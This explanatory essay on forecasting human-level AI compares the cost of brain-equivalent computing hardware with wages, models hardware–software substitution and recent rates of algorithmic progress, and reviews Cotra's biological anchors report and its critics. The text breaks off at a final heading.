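His original date now looks better than the revised one, at least for arithmetic. In late 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9×10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits, although most of these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Memory has not kept up. Moravec thought a brain-equivalent machine would also need about 10¹⁴ bytes, and $1,000 worth of AI chips has far less.

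The futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Grace calculated that hardware with that capacity cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015 and would fall to $100 an hour around 2019. Her starting price was probably too high. It matches the figure in AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices*, about $3 for 10⁹ FLOP/s. Two years later, AI Impacts estimated that GPUs cost 10 to 100 times less, and attributed most of the difference to error because it did not believe hardware had improved that quickly. Hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate may therefore have reached $100 an hour before 2019. It had certainly done so by early 2023, when the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about nine times the FLOP/s required.

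Sandberg and Bostrom predicted in 2008 when $1 million would buy enough hardware to emulate a brain. Grace lists their dates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. They made one set of predictions from the price of supercomputers and another from the price of ordinary computers:

| FLOP/s needed | From supercomputer prices | From ordinary computer prices |
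|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

Only the 2019 supercomputer date has passed, and it was too early. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought AI chips with about 9×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly a tenth of the 10¹⁸ needed. If that figure grows 49% a year, it will reach 10¹⁸ in about 2032, 13 years after the supercomputer date and ten years before the other date, 2042.

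Grace got 2027, 2043 and 2055 for the same three levels, using her own price data and a wage of $100 an hour. With Epoch AI's prices and growth rate, the dates become about 2029, 2052 and 2070. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than the tenfold every four years she assumed, and the difference grows over several decades.

### The price of a brain by the hour

An hourly price is easier to compare with a wage. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for one in 2025. Over a three-year life of about 26,000 hours, the chip costs about $1 an hour. This hourly price and the ones that follow are calculated from the chip price and are not Epoch AI's own estimates.

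If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, one H100 is enough, and the hardware costs $1 an hour. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would require 100 chips costing $100 an hour in total, which is the figure AI Impacts uses for a human worker. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would require a million chips costing $1 million an hour in total.

The average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s. At that price, hardware to match a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about 43 cents an hour, and $100 an hour pays for about 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

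### What the chip price leaves out

#### Precision and real speed

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so comparing AI Impacts' 2017 prices, which were for 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, directly with 16-bit prices exaggerates the improvement. At 32 bits, Epoch AI's figure of 1.4×10¹² bit-operations would be about 4×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, and the upper value of H would still be nearly three years away at the end of 2025. At 8 bits, it would be nearly 18×10¹⁰, already past the upper value. Nobody knows how precise the arithmetic has to be to do what a brain does. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speeds, but notes that AI training typically uses lower precision and so may run faster in practice.

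All these speeds are theoretical maximums, and real programs often run slower because a chip's arithmetic units have to wait for data. AI Impacts thought the quoted speeds of GPUs were somewhere between slightly optimistic and ten times too high. In the worst case, matching a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take ten H100s instead of one.

Theoretical speed can also understate improvements. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

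#### Memory

Memory may be the most serious omission from the hourly prices, which assume that a machine with enough FLOP/s also has enough memory. Storing a brain's synapses at one byte each would take thousands of V100 chips. These would cost at least $30 million, or more than $1,000 an hour over three years, even if a single V100 could do all the arithmetic the brain needs. The cost per worker would be lower if many copies of an AI shared the same stored numbers, or if the AI did not need a byte for every synapse.

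Memory already accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and memory prices rose sharply in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier.

#### Servers, power and buildings

A chip needs a server to run, which adds to the cost. In 2015, AI Impacts found that a complete server cost about 36% more than its processors. The difference seems to be larger now. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a 2026 asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. Including the server raises the hourly cost per chip from $1 to about $1.50.

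The server also needs electricity, cooling, a network and a building. In Epoch AI's model of a large AI data centre, servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. If the same share applied to H100s, the full cost would be about $2.60 an hour. This figure is rough because the model is for newer servers and its result depends heavily on how long they last. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of the data centre at about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven.

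#### Rising rents

Rental prices, which already include most of these costs, rose in 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, 2026).

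Rents also rose for newer chips. By October they were up 120% since January for Nvidia's B200 and 160% for its H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, so the assumed three-year life may be too short. At the end of November, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

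Brain-equivalent hardware could become cheaper than a human worker and then more expensive again. The AI Impacts formula does not allow for this, because it assumes that hardware gets cheaper every year. If a brain performs 5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, renting the fifty H100s needed to match it would have cost $85 an hour in October 2025, less than a $100-an-hour worker, but about $118 an hour five months later.

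SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI, especially for agents that write software. It argues that if AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost, rents could go much higher before customers cut back. The price of hardware therefore depends partly on how useful AI is. If AI could replace $100-an-hour workers for $10 an hour, employers would compete for chips, and the price could rise well above $10 an hour until manufacturers caught up with demand.

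### Which brain estimates are already affordable

The table gives the hourly cost of enough H100s to match different estimates of the brain's computing power. The last column uses the October 2026 rent and assumes the worst case for real speed, in which the chips run at a tenth of their theoretical maximum.

| Brain estimate, in FLOP/s | Chips alone, at $1 an hour | Rented, at $2.74 an hour | Rented, at a tenth of full speed |
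|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | $0.10 | $0.27 | $2.70 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith) | $1 | $2.74 | $27 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, and the low end for AI Impacts) | $10 | $27 | $274 |
| 10¹⁷ (the top of Carlsmith's range from counting spikes) | $100 | $274 | $2,740 |
| 3.4×10¹⁷ (the high end for AI Impacts) | $340 | $930 | $9,300 |
| 10¹⁸ (emulation of spiking neurons) | $1,000 | $2,740 | $27,400 |
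| 10²¹ (a neural network for every neuron) | $1 million | $2.7 million | $27 million |

If the brain's computing speed is estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, hardware that matches it costs less than $100 an hour even in the worst case. At 10¹⁶, the hardware is also affordable unless real programs run far below its theoretical speed. At 10¹⁷, affordability depends on whether the employer counts only the cost of the chips or the full rental price.

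If matching the brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more, the hardware still costs more than a human worker. Counting only chip prices, the cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would fall to $100 an hour in about 2029 if computation per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, and the cost of 10²¹ FLOP/s would reach that level in about 2046.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, as Carlsmith estimates, and memory is not an obstacle, the necessary hardware already rents for a few dollars an hour.

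## How hardware and software substitute for each other

Hardware that matches the brain may already be cheap, yet no machine can do everything a person can. How surprising this is depends on how far better software can make up for weaker hardware, and vice versa. The traditional hardware argument assumes that neither can make up for the other. As Grace points out, it treats the date of human-level hardware as the earliest possible date for human-level AI, as if AI needed both a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed quality of software.

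### One ability, many combinations

The programs Grace compares for the board game Go choose their moves by simulating many continuations of the game, and more hardware lets them run more simulations. With enough hardware for 64 simulations, MoGo, a top program, played as well as FatMan, a weak one, did with enough for 1,024. Each of FatMan's simulations seems to have taken less computation, so the difference in hardware was probably less than sixteenfold, but extra hardware clearly made up for worse software.

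Grace draws this trade-off as a curve, with hardware on one axis and software quality on the other. Every point on the curve is a combination that produces human-level ability, and the brain is one of those points. Engineers improve both hardware and software over time, and they reach human-level AI when their best combination meets the curve. They could do so with far more or far less hardware than the brain has.

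Computers beat the best human chess player before they matched the brain's estimated computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, even the fastest supercomputer performed only about a sixtieth of the operations per second that Moravec attributed to the brain. Someone who regarded the brain as a chess-playing machine could have applied the hardware argument and wrongly predicted that computers would match the best players once they matched the brain.

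Grace accepts that the brain evolved for things other than chess, so it is unsurprising that engineers could write a more efficient chess player. But she adds that the brain did not obviously evolve to do AI research either, so a program for that job might also need less than human-level hardware. Such a program would have much larger economic effects than a chess program.

Grace had no strong reason to think that human engineers write better or worse software than evolution did. If the two possibilities are equally likely, human-level AI is as likely to arrive before human-level hardware as after it, so the date of that hardware is the median forecast for AI. But Grace thought AI was only moderately more likely to arrive around that date than at other times.

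### A model with two numbers

A simple model shows how the order can go either way. Let h be the computing power that a human worker's wage can buy, as a multiple of the brain's. Let s be the efficiency of the best software, also compared with the brain's, so that software with an s of 1/100 needs 100 operations for each one the brain would need. The brain itself has an h of 1 and an s of 1. Human-level AI at human cost arrives when

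h × s = 1

At that moment s equals 1/h, so either both numbers are exactly 1, or one is above 1 and the other below it. They cannot both be above 1, because their product would have reached 1 earlier.

Suppose a worker's wage buys hardware equal to a hundredth of a brain today, and that this amount grows 1.49-fold a year, in line with recent chip prices. Hardware will then reach human level in about 11.5 years. Suppose also that software becomes six times as efficient every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates roughly this rate for the efficiency of training, and this example uses the same rate for running a finished system. The product of h and s then grows 8.94-fold a year.

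If s starts at 1/10,000, the product starts at one millionth and reaches 1 after

log(10⁶) / log(8.94) = 6.3 years

By then, h has risen to about 0.12 and s to about 8. Human-level AI arrives more than five years before human-level hardware, on machines with about an eighth of the brain's computing power.

If s starts at 10⁻¹⁰, the calculation becomes

log(10¹²) / log(8.94) = 12.6 years

This time h is about 1.5 and s is about 0.65, so AI arrives a year after the hardware. The two would arrive together if s started at about one billionth. These starting values are invented, because nobody knows how efficiently today's software could do everything a person does, or whether any amount of hardware would be enough for it to do so.

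The model also implies that a better brain estimate would not settle the date of AI. Suppose a wage buys W FLOP/s, the brain performs B and the software needs N to do a person's work. Then h is W/B and s is B/N, so their product is W/N, which does not depend on B. If the brain turns out to perform ten times as many operations as forecasters thought, human-level hardware comes almost six years later at current growth rates, but AI arrives on the same date because the software needs no more computation. Forecasters use B because they do not know N and hope the two are close.

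### When one factor counts for more

Multiplying h by s assumes that a tenfold improvement in software is worth exactly as much as a tenfold improvement in hardware. That is true by definition if s is the efficiency of doing everything a person does. But researchers can measure efficiency only on existing tests, and a tenfold gain on those might bring human-level AI much less than ten times closer. Hardware might also be worth more or less than its size suggests. Two exponents allow for this:

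hᵃ × sᵇ = 1

If a is 1 and b is 0.1, a tenfold improvement in software has the same effect as a 1.26-fold improvement in hardware. If the exponents are swapped, software counts for ten times as much as hardware on a logarithmic scale. In the extreme case, neither can replace the other, and AI arrives only when h and s have both reached 1. The table applies these rules to the two invented examples, in which hardware reaches human level after 11.5 years.

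| Rule for human-level AI | Years if software starts at 1/10,000 | Years if software starts at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight: h × s = 1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Hardware dominates: h × s⁰·¹ = 1 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| Software dominates: h⁰·¹ × s = 1 | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| No substitution: h and s must both reach 1 | 11.5 | 12.9 |

When hardware dominates, a millionfold difference in the starting quality of software moves the date of human-level AI by less than two and a half years, and in either case AI reaches human level fairly close to when computers match the brain. Grace describes the same possibility, in which saving a little hardware takes a great deal of clever software, so many different designs need about as much hardware as the brain. When software dominates, the date when computers match the brain is almost useless for forecasting human-level AI.

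The traditional argument assumes that AI cannot match people before computer hardware matches the brain. This is true only if hardware and software cannot substitute for each other. Faster hardware cannot make up for the limits of some software, such as a chess program, which could not fold laundry on any computer.

In 2015, Grace had no strong evidence about which shape the curve has, and had seen only partial data for chess and Go. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) reports that researchers also didn't know how a general AI's performance would change with more hardware. If performance rises faster than the amount of hardware, large machines are better value than small ones. For example, if performance rises with the amount of hardware to the power of 1.5, a machine that cost as much as 1,000 workers would perform about 32,000 times as well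 as a machine that cost as much as one. The large machine could match 1,000 workers at a time when the small one could do only about 1/32 of one worker's job.

The exponent also depends on the measure of performance. In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, each doubling of hardware adds 20 points of IQ. The gains look slow on that scale, but an AI 20 points above the smartest person might solve scientific problems that thousands of researchers have failed to solve.

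### Insects, dogs and the pace of progress

Moravec believed that computing power sets the pace of AI, which in this model means that hardware dominates. Comparisons with simpler animals seem to support him. If AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, it might reach human-level intelligence when computers match the human brain.

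Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments about AI risk, doubts the comparison. In a comment quoted in Issawiki's *Hardware argument for AI timelines*, he recalls often hearing that recent AI systems had roughly insect-level intelligence and that computers had only recently reached insect-level power. But Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached approximately insect level in the 1970s, thanks to computers of insect-level power, and Moravec made a similar claim about then-recent systems in *Mind Children*. If observers could judge machines built decades apart to be insect-level, the label is too loose to show that intelligence and computing power reached that level at the same time.

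Issawiki proposes testing the argument on other animals. Suppose computing power equal to a dog's brain became cheap in 1990, and thirty years later no machine had a dog's general abilities. That would be evidence that hardware is not enough. If the delay were about the same for several animals, a forecaster could add it to the date of human-level hardware. The wiki gives no real dates. Anyone trying this would also first have to decide what counts as dog-level intelligence, the same difficulty Garfinkel found with insects.

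### How fast software improves

Language models provide better evidence, because researchers can compare how much computation different models need to get the same test scores. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then fitted an equation:

capability = c × log(F) + q

F is the computation used to train the model, c is how much extra computation helps, and q is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms let a model reach the same capability with less training computation, so the equation describes a curve like Grace's. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. With an average c of 0.168, the training computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

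The estimate of c comes from just three families of Llama models, each with four members that share training methods. One family alone implies that the computation needed falls fourfold a year, and another implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gives the highest figure, but found no good reason to exclude it.

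On the same scale, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. Better algorithms would have added roughly 0.3 a year without any increase in training computation, so they account for a little over half of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess for their share, perhaps 60% or 80%.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It tracks the least computation any model has used to reach a level of capability that others had already reached. Part of the difference may come from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used an unusually large amount of computation for the capability they got, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. Matching an existing system may also be easier than advancing the frontier, which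 human-level AI requires.

#### The cost of running a model

All these figures concern training, whereas s in the model describes running a finished system. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring s in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

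Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. To allow for competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which sell for close to their operating cost because any company can run them. After also dividing out the falling price of hardware, they were left with a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. At that rate, one year of software progress equals nearly three years of hardware progress at 49% a year.

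If software improves threefold a year instead of sixfold, human-level AI arrives after 9.2 years in the first invented example and 18.5 years in the second. It still comes before the hardware in the first example, but it now comes seven years after the hardware in the second.

The pace also varies with the level of performance. Prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The total cost of running the tests stayed the same or rose, because the newest models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. Developers used some of the efficiency gain to make models more capable.

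#### Gains without a better base model

Anthropic has published evidence from its own models that software matters more than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some of those that advanced the frontier.

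Kaplan compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well they compress text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The later o3 has almost the same loss, 0.902, and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. These figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article.

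The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. But this stage also uses computation, and models such as o1 and o3 work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more expensive to run. So some apparent software progress comes from finding better ways to use more hardware.

### Whether better algorithms need more hardware

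The model assumes that hardware and software improve independently. Ho and colleagues make a similar assumption, that an improved algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that suggest the proportion varies with scale. The experiments were meant to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

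They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much extra computation the models without them needed to reach the same result. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than tenfold. The largest saving came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more computation.

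Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the scale of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from early transformers. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the improvement the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts), so the 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation.

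If they are right, much of what forecasters count as software progress would not have happened without larger computers. If developers had kept using the transformer and only bought more chips, its advantage over the LSTM would have grown each year, and the measurements would have shown algorithmic progress without any new invention.

Growth in computation inflates the measured gain from new algorithms, but Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the distortion is small when companies measure progress often. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had used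 the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would have needed 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The distortion is much smaller over one year than over a decade.

#### Hardware for experiments

Researchers also need hardware to find better algorithms in the first place, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

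software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company gets ten times as much labour (including work by AI) but no more research compute, its software progresses only about 3.5 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, the company would also need ten times the research compute.

Tadepalli applies this to Anthropic. The evaluation group METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR estimated that help from AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. Once he allows for this,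 he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if METR is right, its finding concerns the computation in training runs, and does not show that software would keep improving at this pace if Anthropic's total supply of hardware stopped growing.

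#### How far software could go on fixed hardware

Greenblatt's formula has no upper limit. With enough labour, software could progress at any speed on the same computers. Economists often use a different formula, in which a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

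Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all starting at 1, and ρ describes how easily compute and labour replace each other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes. One estimate of ρ, from American manufacturing, is −0.4, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. The limit is 32 times at −0.2 and twice at −1.

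Forethought thinks the economic estimates are too pessimistic for AI research. The estimates come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Economists also measured the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments.

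Researchers can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than they could ten years ago, because those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which a shortage of compute makes little difference until research labour has grown enormously.

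On this view, software can improve a great deal without more hardware, but probably not indefinitely. The rates of threefold or sixfold a year come from a period when developers' computing power was growing quickly, so they are likely too high for a period of slower growth.

### When hardware passes the threshold and AI does not arrive

Recent chip prices and growth rates imply that $100 an hour has bought 10¹⁶ FLOP/s since about 2018. If that is enough to match a brain, we have had human-level hardware for about eight years without human-level AI. This is evidence against the view that human-level AI depends almost entirely on hardware, though its strength depends on how reliable the brain estimate is.

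Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief that hardware is nearly everything, so that AI should follow within a few years of the hardware. If that is true, there might be a 10% chance of still having no human-level AI after eight years. If software matters at least as much as hardware, the chance might be 90%. When the forecaster is certain that hardware passed the threshold in 2018, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for the hardware view:

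(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Now suppose the forecaster gives the brain estimate only a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise expects the brain to need more hardware than anyone can yet buy for $100 an hour. In that case the hardware view also predicts that there is no human-level AI today. Its overall chance of being consistent with what has happened is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55%, and the result becomes

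(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 38%

With 90% trust in the brain estimate, the answer would be 17%. Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, which would support somewhat more than 50% trust. Doubts about memory would lower that trust.

The absence of human-level AI should also make the forecaster trust the brain estimate less. In the example that began with 50% trust, the probability that the estimate is right falls to about 34%. If the forecaster had begun certain that human-level AI depends almost entirely on hardware, it would fall to 9%, because the most likely explanation would then be that the brain computes more than estimated.

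The evidence helps much less in choosing between views in which software matters. A forecaster who expected software to take another five years and one who expected it to take another fifty would both have predicted no human-level AI by now. The evidence also does not show that what is missing is a better idea, since hardware powerful enough to run a human-level system may still be far too weak to train one.

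## Why training an AI can need far more hardware than running it

Training an AI system means running it millions or billions of times, with small adjustments along the way. A machine just fast enough to run the finished system could therefore take years or centuries to train it.

Training Carlsmith's image classifier took a billion times as much computation as using it to label one picture, so a machine that could label ten pictures a second would need about three years to train it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself during training, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

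In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith gives the hardware needed for training as a reason not to expect human-level AI soon, even if his brain estimate is right. But training also uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write directly. Forecasters can therefore partly estimate how hard the software is to create by estimating how much computation training needs, whereas earlier forecasters had to guess.

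### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in a 2020 draft report called Bio Anchors. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. To answer, she needed to know how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure that, so she estimated it from six comparisons with biology, called anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of the report, describes them.

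The lifetime anchor assumes that training a model takes as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at age 18 would lower it only to about 6×10²³. Fugaku, the supercomputer of 2020, could have performed 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

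The evolution anchor is much higher, because a newborn's brain is already the product of a long search. It counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Nematodes (tiny worms) are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal.

Three neural network anchors start from the computation needed to run the model. Cotra took the brain's FLOP/s and adjusted the figure because engineers' software may be less efficient. She used this to estimate how many parameters the model would have, and then used experiments on existing models to estimate how many data points it would need. The training computation is

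FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per data point × number of data points

The three anchors differ in the number of seconds per data point, which Cotra called the effective horizon. A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every word, so its horizon is very short. A system learning to run a company might have to act for a year before getting feedback on whether a decision was good.

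Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ data points (both numbers are invented). Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second, about 10³⁵ with a horizon of two weeks, and about 3×10³⁶ with a horizon of a year.

The genome anchor uses the human genome, instead of the brain, to estimate the number of parameters. The genome has about three billion letters, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra combined this smaller number with a long horizon.

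She then weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. She made a small adjustment because the lifetime anchor gave substantial probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. The result gave some probability to every amount from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. It also allowed for the possibility that no amount would be enough with 2020 methods, according to Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023).

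### From training computation to a date

Cotra made three more forecasts to estimate when such a training run would become affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years for 50 years, better algorithms to reduce the computation needed, and companies and governments to spend more on their largest training runs. Her median date for an affordable transformative model was about 2052.

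Forecasters combine these trends into effective compute, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency that algorithms have gained since a chosen year. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is

years = log(FLOP required / FLOP used today) / log(yearly growth)

OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If a transformative model needed 10³⁵ FLOP, or 10¹² times as much, and effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the wait would be log(10¹²) / log(3.6), or about 22 years, until 2042. No company can increase its spending at the same rate for decades, so a forecast that allowed for this would give a later date.

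The 3.6-fold rate is roughly what Cotra and Davidson expected, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the expected rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had actually grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

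At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, the wait in the example falls from 22 years to 12, and the date moves from 2042 to about 2032. When Crox put the new rates into a more detailed model that Davidson published in 2023, the model's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

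Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't work directly on reducing the computation needed for something nobody has built. Alexander explains the error differently, saying that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

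He thinks the forecast was otherwise remarkably good, since AI did improve mainly through larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency. But the new date of 2030 is weak evidence for the model, because it matches what many forecasters now believe rather than something that has happened. Nobody has trained an AGI yet, so nobody knows whether the anchors gave the right amount of computation.

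In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to 2040. By November 2026 she worked at METR, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for AI causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development.

### Whether biology is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. Nobody in 1900 could have used an estimate of a bird's energy use to predict when people would build an aeroplane, or how much fuel it would burn.

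One reply is that Cotra's model already allows for better methods, since a design that learns with much less computation than a brain would count as algorithmic progress and bring the predicted date closer. Yudkowsky did not think this was enough, because he expected a change of approach too large and sudden to fit a steady rate of improvement. He also thought researchers would look for a new approach if the current one seemed likely to take until the 2050s.

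As of early 2026, Alexander saw no such change. The largest break he found in the trends since Cotra's forecast came around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and he thought it was too small to explain her error. Yudkowsky was still closer than Cotra on timing. He had argued for an earlier date because either the existing approach would work sooner than she expected or somebody would find another, and the existing approach has worked sooner.

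*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* defends Yudkowsky's point about method. It argues that estimating the computation needed for AGI is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, kept her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimate. The main remaining disagreement is over how much computation AGI needs. Measured rates of progress can correct the second half of Cotra's calculation, but her estimate of the computation needed, the first half, still depends on how closely training resembles what brains or evolution did.

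Evidence about the horizon is more helpful, though indirect. Alexander notes that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he rules out the seconds-based anchor. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. Keeping only a brain-based anchor and a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's date.

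However, an AI may not need to be trained on tasks as long as the ones it can do. Language models did much of their learning by predicting one word at a time, and they can now work for hours. If that continues, a short training horizon may be enough for much longer tasks, in which case the anchors with long horizons are too high.

#### Twenty orders of magnitude

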